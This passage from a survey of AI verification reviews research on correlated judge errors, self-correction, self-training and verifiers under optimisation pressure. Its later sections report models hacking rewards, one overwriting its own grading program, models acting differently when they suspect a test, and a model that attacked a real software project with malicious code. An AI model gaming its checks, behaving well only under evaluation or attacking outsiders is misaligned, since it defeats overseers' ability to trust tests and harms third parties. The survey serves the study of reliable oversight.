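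The findings still conflict on how much a different model family helps. The larger study by Gorbett and colleagues is better evidence here because it compares pairs of models within and across families and accounts for differences in accuracy and size. But it used probes and fixed claims, so a different family might help more when one model checks another's written answers.

### Two kinds of rubric judge

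Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested whether a judge with a different design makes different mistakes. Their paper, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, used the newest models of any of these studies. A decision model returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text, while an ordinary language model can reason before it answers. They compared two decision models, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with the language models GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each judge gave 5,003 verdicts on essays, chatbot replies and other texts that people had already rated.

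The researchers took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets of graded ratings, 84 in all. The three language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96%. If their errors had been independent, the rate would have been about 50%, even allowing for each judge's tendency to grade too harshly or too leniently. For the Decider, the figures were 87% and 48%. Replacing the three models with more expensive ones from the same companies lowered the repeat rate only to 95% for Jev's errors and 80% for the Decider's.

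Disputed labels are a problem here too. Where several people had rated each text, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on items the raters disagreed about. Selecting confident errors also tends to select bad labels, since a judge is often confident because it is right. But across all of Jev's errors, not just the confident ones, the language models still repeated its answer more often than expected if their errors were independent. This was true on every set of graded ratings, by 19 to 34 percentage points on six sets and by 9 on the seventh.

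The test also does not show what a judge with a separate origin would do. Perplexity built the Decider by further training a Qwen language model, partly on labels from a model closely related to GPT-5.6 Luna. TypeSafe has not disclosed how it trained Jev. The two kinds of judge produce their verdicts differently, but they may have learned from much of the same material.

Rao and Callison-Burch also used the recorded verdicts to simulate a common way of combining judges. The decision model kept the verdicts it was confident about and passed the rest to one of the three cheaper language models. This often matched the best language model at less than half the cost. But it never beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 percentage points, even when the researchers used the correct answers to choose the confidence threshold. Combining judges could add little when Jev went first, because when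 its confident verdicts were wrong, the language models were usually wrong too.

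## Self-checking and self-training without outside evidence

A model that checks its own answer shares its weights and training data with the system it is checking, and usually the whole conversation as well. If the strict version of the claim were right, such a check could never be reliable. When a model reviews an answer before giving it to the user, a bad check spoils that one answer, but when developers train the model on its own verdicts, a bad check can also affect its later answers to other questions.

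### Reviewing an answer without help

An early study, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), found that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes did worse after trying. Some more favorable results had depended on feedback based on the correct answers. For example, if an experimenter lets a model revise only its wrong answers, revision cannot lower its accuracy.

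Newer models do better, but mainly on certain tasks. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five models answer questions and then revise their answers without tools or feedback. Some questions were satisfiability puzzles, which ask for true-or-false values that meet a list of conditions, and others were multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-level test. In the table, "fixed" and "spoiled" are shares of all questions.

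| | Puzzles right, before and after | Fixed | Spoiled | Exam right, before and after | Fixed | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6%, 65.0% | 32.5% | 2.1% | 9.5%, 12.5% | 9.0% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7%, 82.9% | 22.6% | 0.4% | 16.5%, 23.5% | 15.5% | 8.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6%, 93.6% | 17.9% | 0% | 11.0%, 13.5% | 11.0% | 8.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6%, 92.7% | 14.5% | 0.4% | 13.5%, 20.0% | 15.0% | 8.5% |
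| Gemini Pro (3 for puzzles, 2.5 for exam) | 97.0%, 100% | 3.0% | 0% | 34.2%, 35.4% | 10.6% | 9.3% |

Finding a solution to one of these puzzles can take a long search, but checking one only requires going through the conditions one at a time. The exam questions have no such list of conditions to check. Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced more than three quarters of its right exam answers with wrong ones, and ended with slightly more right answers only because it had so many wrong ones to fix.

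Some of the improvement on the puzzles may come from having a second try rather than from checking. But models that only tried again would probably have replaced some of their right answers with wrong ones, and these models almost never did.

Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, often check their work without being asked. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined eight of them and found that the text after the first complete answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4% to 3.5%. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), DeepSeek-R1's checks after its first answer fixed only five failed answers, all of which had failed only because of their formatting. Both studies leave out mistakes that a model catches before it reaches a complete answer, and most of the useful checking may happen at that stage.

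Repeatedly asking a model to improve its answer does not help much either. In *The Mirror Loop*, DeVilling (2025) asked three small models from 2024 to improve their answers ten times in a row. The 144 sequences covered arithmetic, code, explanation and reflection. In the sequences without outside help, the amount of text that changed per round fell from 0.193 to 0.087, on a scale where 0 means no change. Accuracy on the arithmetic and code tasks stayed level or fell slightly. In other sequences, DeVilling supplied one outside check at the third round, such as a calculation, and the amount of change rose by 28% afterwards.

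The accuracy result is more informative than the figures for how much text changed. A model with the right answer should stop changing it, so less change can be a good sign. The rebound shows only that new information led the models to rewrite more, not that they became more accurate.

### Agents that test their own work

A coding agent can run its program as well as reread it. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied ten agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. For each run, they found the point at which the agent first had a complete solution, rebuilt that state on a fresh machine and ran the official tests. They could then compare the true result with the agent's own check.

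The agents checked 99.5% of their solutions but detected only 61% of the wrong ones. When a check reported an error, the solution was wrong 93% of the time, but only 52% of the solutions that passed were right. The checks passed 90% of right solutions and about 39% of wrong ones, so a right solution was only about 2.3 times as likely to pass as a wrong one.

The agents also repaired only 49% of the errors they detected, but the share of correct solutions still rose by an average of 25 percentage points between the first complete solution and the final one. An agent's own tests can therefore be a good way to improve its work even if they give others little reason to trust it.

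These checks do use outside evidence. The agent chooses the commands, but the computer determines their results, which are therefore the kind of evidence the anchor version requires. This evidence helps only if the agent acts on it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. These figures don't measure how often agents ignore evidence in general, because many runs in which an agent used the evidence would have succeeded and so would not be in the sample.

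### What a fresh context removes

Reviewing an answer in the conversation that produced it can also make a model less likely to correct its errors. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compared how models handled the same error in their own output and in text from someone else, and found that they often corrected it only in the other person's text. The average "blind spot", which measures this difference, was 64.5%. Models often did correct themselves when made to continue with a word such as "But" or "However", so they had the necessary knowledge and were not using it.

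A model's judgment of a text also depends on where the text appears in the conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), models rated identical outputs as more correct and less harmful when the outputs appeared as the model's own earlier reply. Telling a model that it had written the text did not by itself produce the bias. Reasoning models showed the bias too, and it seemed to be stronger for worse actions. An earlier draft can also influence a model that has already rejected it. *Contextual Drag* (2026) used Game of 24, a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24, and selected cases in which the model had correctly called the draft wrong. The next attempts still generally resembled the draft in structure, although models in the Nemotron family were less affected.

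The obvious remedy is to start a new conversation and show the model only the finished text. Song (2026) tested this in *Cross-Context Review*, using Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 programs, documents and scripts, each with five planted errors. Song scored each review by F1, which is high only if the review finds most of the errors and raises few false alarms.

| Type of review | F1 |
|---|---|
| New session, finished text only | 28.6% |
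| Same session | 27.1% |
| New session, with the original instructions | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 21.7% |

Song's original analysis found a clear advantage for the new session over all three alternatives. After Song excluded one run whose records nobody could verify, only the new session's advantage over a second review in the same session remained significant. The new session still missed 73% of the errors. The experiment also provides little evidence about false beliefs that writer and reviewer share, because the errors were planted and the model might never have made them itself.

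Starting a new conversation can remove the influence of an earlier draft, but the model's weights stay the same. Brilliant (2026), in *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs*, therefore calls this approach an engineering heuristic, not a theoretical solution.

### Repeating a weak check many times

Even an unreliable self-check can help if a model uses it often enough. In *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (2025), Liu, Zheng and colleagues had a model solve a problem, write a report on its solution, write a new solution using the report, and repeat the last two steps many times. The loop continued even if the model reported that its solution was correct.

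They describe the loop as a Markov chain, a process in which the chances at each step depend only on the current state. The state here is whether the current solution is correct or incorrect. Let p_IC be the probability that one round turns an incorrect solution into a correct one, and p_CI the probability of the reverse. If a share c of many parallel runs is correct, then one round later

new c = c × (1 − p_CI) + (1 − c) × p_IC

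The share stops changing when as many runs go wrong as go right in each round, which happens at

c = p_IC / (p_IC + p_CI)

Most runs therefore end up correct whenever p_IC is greater than p_CI, even if both are small. With p_IC at 3% and p_CI at 2%, the share of correct runs approaches 60%. If no run is correct at the start, 24% are correct after 10 rounds and 59% after 80. A majority vote among the runs then picks the right answer. The vote can succeed even if p_IC is somewhat smaller than p_CI, because the incorrect runs may be split among many different answers.

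Liu and colleagues tried this with an 8-billion-parameter model on 60 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. A majority vote among 128 ordinary attempts had failed on nine of the problems. The loop solved five of those nine, including one that the model had never solved in 128 attempts. It used a lot of computation, and one difficult problem took 80 rounds and about 10 million tokens.

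A simplified version of the loop explains where the condition on p_IC and p_CI comes from. Suppose the model retains any solution that its check passes, and replaces any that it rejects with a fresh one that has probability p of being correct. Then p_IC is p × P(reject | wrong), p_CI is (1 − p) × P(reject | correct), and

long-run odds of being correct = p/(1 − p) × P(reject | wrong) / P(reject | correct)

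A check that rejects half of the wrong solutions and a tenth of the correct ones is poor, but over many rounds it multiplies the odds of a correct solution by five. If it rejects wrong and correct solutions equally often, more rounds don't help. If it never rejects one particular wrong solution, a run that reaches that solution stays there. Someone who sees only the verdicts can't tell these cases apart.

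The results from Stav and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how more rounds of revision might affect scores on other tasks. If the rates in the exam column stayed the same, Claude Haiku 4.5 would level off at about 14% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at about 37%, barely above their scores after one revision. The real figures would not match these exactly, because questions differ in difficulty.

### A ceiling on self-improvement

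A model that judges answers better than it writes them can also be trained using its own judgments. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025) studied one such procedure in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*. The model writes several answers to each question and scores them. It discards the low-scoring answers, selects the remaining answer to which it assigns the highest probability relative to length, and trains on it.

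Let U_s be the model's average uncertainty about its ordinary answers and U_v its average uncertainty about the selected ones, with lower values counting as better. The solver–verifier gap is G = U_s − U_v. Sun and colleagues assume that this gap drives improvement in both:

dU_s/dt = −αE

dU_v/dt = −βE

E ≈ kG − b

Here t is training time, α and β are the rates at which the solver and verifier improve, and k and b are constants. The solver improves faster, so it catches up, the gap shrinks exponentially and progress stops when G reaches b/k. The solver's final uncertainty is

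U_s(end) = U_s(start) − α/(α − β) × (G(start) − b/k)

For example, suppose the solver starts at 1.0 and the verifier at 0.7, the solver improves twice as fast, and b is zero. Both end at 0.4, and further training adds nothing. Sun and colleagues found that uncertainty in several real models followed roughly exponential curves. They also found that when outside help is limited, using it early or late makes little difference.

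The equations describe the curves better than they explain them. If the verifier still starts at 0.7 but the solver starts at 1.2 instead of 1.0, the final uncertainty is 0.2, so a solver that starts out worse ends up better. This happens because the verifier improves for as long as the gap remains, which seems unlikely to hold in general. A more serious problem is that the equations track uncertainty rather than error. A model that grows more confident in a false answer counts as improving, so the predicted ceiling applies to confidence rather than accuracy.

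### A closed loop and an open one

If a model trains only to imitate its own unfiltered output, it has nothing to gain even in theory. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, show this with a standard formula. If Q is the old model's distribution of outputs and R the new model's, the expected training loss is

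loss = H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

H(Q), the entropy of the old model's outputs, doesn't depend on the new model. D(Q‖R) measures how far the new model departs from the old one, and it is zero only if they are identical. The best possible new model is therefore an exact copy. In a simple version with a finite set of outputs, a new model that copies the frequencies in N samples also loses on average 1/N of the diversity in each generation, because rare outputs are sometimes missing from the samples.

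A little outside data can prevent this. Suppose it makes up half of the first generation's target, a third of the second's, a quarter of the third's and so on. The original error then shrinks to a half, a third, a quarter and so on, approaching zero even though the outside share does too. If the shares are instead a quarter, a ninth, a sixteenth and so on, the error never falls below half its original size. The anchor version therefore requires outside evidence to have enough total influence, but not to make up a fixed proportion of every target.

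Zenil and colleagues also ran a simulation with 48 binary sequences, each produced by one of 11,250 possible rules. A program received eight bits of a sequence, chose a rule that fitted them, and then received one more bit in each of 14 rounds. In the first version, a closed loop, the chosen rule supplied the extra bit. In the second, an outside source revealed the true bit at a random position. In the third, the source revealed the true bit at the position where the program's uncertainty was highest.

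| Source of the extra bits | Accuracy on later bits | Correct rule found |
|---|---|---|
| The program's own rule | 0.538 | 2.1% |
| True bits at random positions | 0.990 | 87.5% |
| True bits where the program was most uncertain | 1.000 | 100% |

Guessing would give an accuracy of about 0.5. In all three versions, the chosen rule matched every bit the program had accepted, so matching the evidence did not distinguish the loop that had learned nothing from those that had learned almost everything.

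The result is sound but not surprising. In the closed loop, each new bit is predicted by the rule it is supposed to test, so it can never count against that rule. Roxanne's test of her fuel gauge had the same flaw. The other versions received 14 true bits, and it takes only about 13.5 bits of information to single out one rule among 11,250. The "verifier" here was also a source of correct answers rather than a judge that might be wrong.

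The paper's subtitle says that self-improvement and the Singularity "are not near" without symbolic model synthesis, which means building and testing explicit rules or programs. The simulation can't support such a broad conclusion, because it trained no language model and its closed loop had no way to compare several attempts or detect a contradiction. Zenil and colleagues accept that a system can generate nearly all its own training material if something independent, such as the rules of chess or a proof checker, determines what counts as success.

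### Training on a majority vote

Real methods of self-training use the model's output more cleverly. In majority-vote training, developers sample many answers to each question and treat the most common one as correct:

reward = 1 if an answer matches the most common answer, otherwise 0

Self-training can work very well. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites an experiment with the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH-500 mathematics problems. The majority answer among 64 samples was right on 66.4% of the problems before training and 85.2% after. Even a single answer from the trained model was right more often than the majority answer had been before training.

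He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that training on self-generated rewards sharpens a model's existing preferences. Suppose a model answers one question correctly 60% of the time. On another question, it gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time. If training makes the model always give its most common answer, its accuracy rises to 100% on the first question and falls to zero on the second. With every such method the researchers tried, accuracy rose and then fell, and the timing of the fall depended mostly on the model's initial abilities. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) found the same pattern with majority votes. Training remained stable when the researchers removed the questions whose majority answers were wrong, but they needed the correct answers to identify those questions.

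Sharpening each question separately cannot explain how a wrong majority answer becomes a right one. Wilson and colleagues point out that the model uses the same weights for every question, so training on one question affects its answers to others. At typical batch sizes, less than 1% of the change in a model's output on a question comes from training on that question, so the effect of training on the others can outweigh a wrong label. In one batch, 76 questions had a wrong majority answer, and the researchers estimated that the combined update made right answers more likely on 82% of them.

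Whether the wrong labels do lasting harm depends on whether they all push the weights in the same direction. If wrong labels and correct ones have effects of about the same size, the formula given by Wilson and colleagues becomes

(misdirection)² = ε × (1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e) / (1 + (B − 1)ρ_g)

Misdirection is the size of the sideways error in the update, relative to the update that correct labels would produce. B is the number of questions in the batch, and ε is the share with wrong labels. The correlation ρ_g measures how closely the correct updates for different questions align, and ρ_e measures the same for the errors. If ε is 40% and ρ_g is 0.02, enlarging the batch from 256 to 10,000 questions reduces misdirection from 0.26 to 0.04 when the errors are uncorrelated (ρ_e = 0), but only from 0.45 to 0.40 when they are as correlated as the correct updates (ρ_e = 0.02).

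This is the blind-spot problem again, but with errors shared between questions instead of between judges. Wilson and colleagues tested the idea by reversing correct labels. Reversing up to 30% of them at random did not change the direction of the update, but reversing the same fraction by a rule based on answer length ruined it. In the five models they examined, the errors in majority votes were about as unrelated to each other as random errors.

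Their measurements describe individual updates, and small differences can accumulate. In their experiments, training on correct answers still produced better majority answers on new problems. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) also traces collapse to a direction that many questions share. Removing that direction prevented collapse and restoring it brought collapse back, but the theory's forecasts for individual runs were no more accurate than always predicting collapse.

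### New knowledge or better use of old knowledge

Majority-vote training cannot teach a model who won yesterday's election, however many samples it draws. The questions come from outside, but the rewards add no facts the model did not already have in some form, so by that standard the gains on MATH-500 are not new knowledge.

The gains from self-training are still real. The factors of a large number follow from the number itself, but someone who hasn't calculated them can't use them. Zenil and colleagues make the same distinction between the information a system has and what it can extract with limited computing. Majority-vote training uses 64 attempts at a question to improve the model's single attempts. If a method wins the vote on some questions, training can also strengthen it until the model uses it on other questions where it used to lose. In mathematics, where the answer follows from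 the question, this kind of training can improve a model a lot.

Outside evidence also tends to enter unnoticed. Researchers choose subjects in which the model's majority answer is often right. And since accuracy eventually falls, they have to decide when to stop training, most reliably by testing the model on questions with known answers.

### Slips and stable false beliefs

Self-checking works best on errors that a model does not make every time. If it miscalculates a long sum on two attempts out of ten, another attempt will probably reveal the error, and a majority vote over several attempts will usually remove it. A model can also find contradictions within an answer, or between an answer and the question's conditions.

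A stable false belief produces the same wrong answer every time. If a model always names Sydney as the capital of Australia, asking it again, taking a majority vote of its answers and measuring its confidence will all support Sydney. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that all four types of error detection it tested performed poorly on such errors. Larger models made fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many consistent errors, or more. As models grow, self-checking may therefore miss a larger share of their remaining errors.

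Some errors lie between these two. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that self-checking can't detect planning errors, such as correctly calculating how much money was spent when the question was how much is left. Checking the arithmetic won't reveal this mistake, but rereading the question might, unless the model misreads it the same way each time.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models gained little from verifying their own solutions. As models became stronger, they got worse at checking themselves and better at checking models from other families. One likely reason is that a stronger model makes fewer slips, so more of its remaining errors are ones it would also accept when checking. A different model may not make the same errors, and *Too Consistent to Detect* found more of the errors that a model repeats consistently by adding evidence from a second model's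 activations. But a model that wrongly names Sydney as Australia's capital can also correct itself, with the same weights, if it looks up Australia in an atlas.

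## When a system is trained against its checker

A verifier that starts with no connection to a system can still lose much of its value once developers train the system on the verifier's verdicts. Training makes accepted outputs more common whether or not they are right, so the system may learn to produce wrong outputs that the verifier misses. A milder form of the problem occurs without training, when someone generates many outputs and keeps the one the verifier scores highest.

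### Choosing the best of many

Suppose a system gets half of its answers right, and a checker marks each answer "fail", "good" or "excellent". Out of 1,000 answers, the marks are:

| | Fail | Good | Excellent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 50 | 450 | 0 |
| Wrong answers | 450 | 40 | 10 |

The checker accepts the 500 answers it rates above "fail", and 50 of them (10%) are wrong. Ten of those 50 happen to contain something that makes the checker rate them above every right answer, but they hardly matter in ordinary use.

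Suppose the system writes many answers to each question, and a user takes the one with the highest mark, breaking ties at random.

| Answers per question | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 10 | 17% |
| 100 | 66% |
| 500 | 99% |

The checker is no worse than before, but among 100 answers there is a 63% chance that it marks at least one wrong answer "excellent", and that answer is always selected.

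The user could avoid this by picking at random from all the accepted answers, a rule that *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyzes. The likelihood ratio of a pass then stays at 9, so 90% of accepted answers are right no matter how many answers the system writes.

A checker's random errors can still do harm if some questions are harder than others and the user keeps trying until an answer passes. Suppose the system is right 90% of the time on easy questions and 1% of the time on hard ones, and that half the questions are hard. With one attempt per question, 12% of the accepted answers are wrong. With up to 50 attempts, 46% are wrong, because nearly every hard question now has an accepted answer, and 92% of those answers are wrong. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) points out that test suites and model judges both accept some wrong solutions, so neither can guarantee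 that a solution found this way is correct.

### What training adds

Training a system against its checker makes the outputs that the checker accepts more common, whereas choosing among outputs doesn't change the system. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) divides accepted answers into right ones and wrong ones, called "hacks". Both receive the same reward. If acceptance rises from 60% to 80% while hacks grow from 10% to 40% of accepted answers, the developer's reward chart shows only an improvement, even though the share of all answers that are right falls from 54% to 48%.

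They also worked out when hacks become a larger share of accepted answers. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the directions in which changing the model's weights most quickly increases the log-probability of right answers, hacks and rejected answers. Let q be the share of accepted answers that are hacks. That share grows if

(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The first term is positive if the changes that favor right answers over rejected ones also favor hacks over right answers. For example, if right proofs tend to be longer than rejected ones, and hacks are longer still, then learning to write longer proofs favors hacks. The second term is never negative and grows with q, so hacks can make further hacks more likely. The derivation assumes a fixed verifier that accepts every right answer, and idealized training without random noise.

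Errors that the system cannot exploit are much less dangerous. If a verifier errs at random, right answers still earn more on average than wrong ones. The difference is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates, so 10% false positives and 10% false negatives leave 80% of the original signal. *Checking the Checkers* found across 58 studies that random errors mostly slow learning. In one study, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test. With clean rewards it reached 75.9%. But another model collapsed when only 30% were reversed.

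In another experiment the review covers, researchers planted a flaw that made the verifier accept any answer containing a certain word. The model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% without the flaw. When a planted flaw worked only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it.

A flaw also does more damage if the same trick works on many questions. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) used 64 questions and a verifier that accepted exactly one wrong answer to each, and varied how many questions shared the same wrong answer. The verifier's measured error rate stayed the same, but hacking increased as more questions shared an answer. The effect disappeared when each question had its own copy of the model, so it came from training one set of weights on all the questions. Wilson and colleagues had found the same kind of effect with wrong majority-vote labels.

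Tests on a fixed set of answers can therefore mislead us about how a verifier will perform in training. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) trained a model with a small verifier that had done well on such tests. After about 450 rounds, the verifier's rewards rose well above those GPT-4o gave the same answers. The model's accuracy then fell, and training eventually collapsed.

The experiment with reversed rewards shows that training can succeed even when the system and its checker are coupled, so the strict version of the claim is too strong here as well. But even then, a pass from the training verifier is usually weaker evidence about the trained system than it was about the untrained one.

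### Panels of judges under selection

Developers often try to make hacking harder by averaging the scores of several judges. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, examined what this achieves when someone selects the answer with the highest average. In a simple version of their model, each judge's score is the answer's true quality plus two errors: a shared error c, which is the same for every judge, and an individual error u. For J judges, the variance of the average's error is Var(c) + Var(u)/J, which is the earlier formula for panels in another form. The new part concerns how much the judges disagree:

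expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J

Disagreement reveals only the individual errors, which are also the only ones that averaging reduces. A panel can therefore agree closely and still be less accurate than one that argues, as in this example with four judges:

| | Var(c) | Var(u) | Variance of the average's error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A | 0 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Panel B | 4 | 0.4 | 4.1 | 0.3 |

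Nobody can tell from the scores alone how large the judges' shared error is. If every judge overrates long answers by one mark, the scores are the same as if long answers really were one mark better. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general by showing that adding any amount to an answer's quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves all the scores unchanged. Separating quality from shared error requires outside evidence about quality or further assumptions, much as Pepe and Janes found for medical tests.

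If someone picks the highest-scoring of K answers, the panel's average overstates the chosen answer's quality by at most

√(2v ln K)

on average, apart from any error that is the same for every answer to the question. Here v is the variance of the average's error. For one judge with v = 1, the limit is 2.1 for 10 answers and 3.7 for 1,000. If the judges' errors correlate at 0.5, adding more of them never brings the limit below 71% of its value for one judge. The formula also assumes that very large errors are about as rare as in a normal distribution, so a few answers that the judges wildly overrate could break it. Nor does it automatically cover training, in which the system adapts to the judges.

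If the auditor's outside evidence is another judge's estimate of true quality, that judge's mistakes enter the estimated error of every panel member and look exactly like an error the panel shares. Afrin and Shihab show that two outside measures can correct for this if their errors are unrelated to each other and to the panel's. They suggest combining different kinds of measure, such as an exact check and a judge.

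In the main experiment, a small model wrote 32 answers to each school mathematics question. About 37% of the 120 test questions had at least one right answer among the 32. Selecting by the average score of five judges produced a right answer on 10% of the questions, compared with 7.5% for the best single judge. The full panel selected right answers slightly more often than single judges did in general, and it overstated the quality of the selected answers less. No more complex way of combining the scores clearly beat the plain average. Only 3% of the model's attempts were right, so the results may not carry over to stronger systems.

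### Training against a detector or testing with it

Developers also select whole models, and how they use a test makes a large difference. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (mattmacdermott, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer with a list of training methods, only 10% of which produce an aligned model. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If the developer trains 100 models and tests each at the end, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned models pass, so a passing model has a 50% chance of being aligned.

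If the developer instead adds the test to the training objective, and a misaligned model needs only a small change to pass, training will probably make that change. Almost all 100 models would then pass, and the chance that a passing model is aligned would fall back to 10%. mattmacdermott concludes that developers should use such detectors only for validation, which means testing finished models and discarding those that fail. In the example, the developer would have to train five or six models on average to get one that passes.

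This works for the same reason as picking at random from accepted answers. Each model is a fresh draw, and the developer does not search for the highest score. mattmacdermott admits that real validation only partly fits this description, because developers use earlier results to decide what to try next. Suppose the developer studies the 81 misaligned models that failed and adjusts how each was trained, and 20 of the adjustments hide the problem without fixing it. Then 29 misaligned models pass alongside 9 aligned ones, and the chance that a passing model is aligned falls from 50% to 24%.

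Repeated validation can mislead even if the developer learns nothing from the failures. A commenter on the post objected that the methods probably succeed or fail together, because alignment may be easy or hard in general. Suppose it is equally likely that 20% of the methods work or that none do. The first model still has a 10% chance of being aligned, or 50% if it passes. But a developer who keeps trying until a model passes will eventually get a pass even if no method works, so the model that passes has only about a 35% chance of being aligned. If ten models fail before one passes, that chance is 19%.

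A weak test also gives little protection. If 1% of models are aligned and aligned models are twice as likely to pass as the others, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned.

A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that training on a test can still be the better choice. The odds that a model is aligned after it passes depend on the test's likelihood ratio and on the share of models that were aligned before testing. Training on the test may raise that share while ruining the likelihood ratio. In mattmacdermott's example, training on the test would be better if it raised the share of aligned models from 10% to more than 50%. According to the reply, this is most plausible early in training, before a model can fake good behavior. That is possible, but almost every model would then pass the test, so the developer would need a different test to find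 out whether the training had worked.

### Systems that respond to being tested

A test can also lose its value if the system behaves differently during testing. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) illustrates this with robots that cross a grid containing lava. All 1,000 test layouts have blue guardrails, but in real use half of the layouts have none. One robot avoids the lava everywhere. Another steers by the guardrails and fails without them. A third takes risky shortcuts whenever guardrails are scarce. All three can pass every test without having any concept of a test.

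By the same reasoning as in Li and colleagues' argument about identical records, test results cannot distinguish these robots. Santos-Grueiro adds a useful limit on how much behavior can change. Let I be the mutual information between what the system observes and whether it is in a test, a measure of how much its observations reveal. Then

largest difference in the rate of any behavior ≤ √(2I)

Suppose the best possible guesser, given the system's observations, could tell tests from real use 55% of the time, where chance is 50%. Then the frequency of any behavior could differ between tests and real use by at most 10 percentage points. At 75%, the limit is 50 points. Making tests more realistic lowers this limit. To show that a language model can behave differently when tested, Santos-Grueiro trained a small Llama model to comply when its input clearly signalled an evaluation and to behave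 differently otherwise. This does not show how often ordinary training produces such models.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) encountered the problem while investigating a July 2026 incident in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a security test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 100 simulated security challenges in which they could attack outsiders unrelated to the task. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. Of two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3% of runs and Opus 5.5 in none.

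But the newer Anthropic models also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test. Mythos 5 mentioned this possibility in its written reasoning in only 2% of runs. The investigators could not tell whether the newer models were better aligned or better at recognizing the test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about the explanation.

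A model that suspects it is in a simulation may instead attack more readily, because it thinks nobody is real. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked in 32% of runs, but in 89% of runs it stated in its reasoning that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its attack rate might be lower in a real network.

These findings do not show that past evaluations were wrong. Bad behavior in a test is still important evidence, even if the model writes that its surroundings are simulated, because in July Mythos 5 wrote the same about real people. Good behavior is weaker evidence than it looks, especially from models that often recognize tests. Suppose a model never attacks in 100 runs but mentions a possible test in 60 of them. The 100 clean runs would normally rule out an attack rate above about 3% with 95% confidence, but the 40 runs that don't mention a test rule out only rates above about 7%. Even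 those 40 are imperfect evidence, because a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

Asking the model is not a good substitute for watching it act. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the July incident with added information that the target was a real person unrelated to the test. With enough of this information, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that attacking would harm a real person, but it attacked in every run where it resumed the task instead of being asked.

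### Held-out checks, protected tests and fresh verifiers

Developers do not use a held-out check's verdicts for training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models with either a weak judge, which agreed with a separate panel of judges on 76% to 82% of verdicts, or a strong one, which agreed on 92%. The panel was held out, so the researchers could see when the training judge gave credit that the panel refused. The stronger judge reduced reward hacking but did not end it.

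A held-out panel cannot reveal errors it shares with the training judge. Developers can estimate this overlap by training a model against one detector and measuring how much worse the others become at finding the model's remaining faults. A held-out panel also becomes less independent each time developers use its results to decide what to change, so they may need to reserve another for the final decision.

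The most direct form of coupling occurs when a system can change its own checker. In an experiment in *Checking the Checkers*, a model could overwrite the program that graded it. By the end, the model was hacking in 99.9% of its attempts and solving only 1.2% of the problems. Storing the grading program and test files where the model cannot change them prevents this, but wrong answers can still pass an intact test.

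Developers can repair a verifier, but only for the flaws they notice. During training experiments for *Gaia2* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents, an agent learned to produce increasingly complicated output that led a model judge to accept failures. Adding a general check of the output's style stopped this. The number of errors a repair removes is also a poor measure of progress. In *Wrong the Same Way*, two repairs that removed the same number of errors led to final accuracies up to 38 percentage points apart.

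It is better to look for a verifier's flaws before training starts. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) deliberately damaged a verifier in seven ways and found that tests run before training could predict which of four patterns the training would follow. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) warns that finding no false positives in such tests rules them out only for the cases tried. Training may produce outputs that the testers never thought of.

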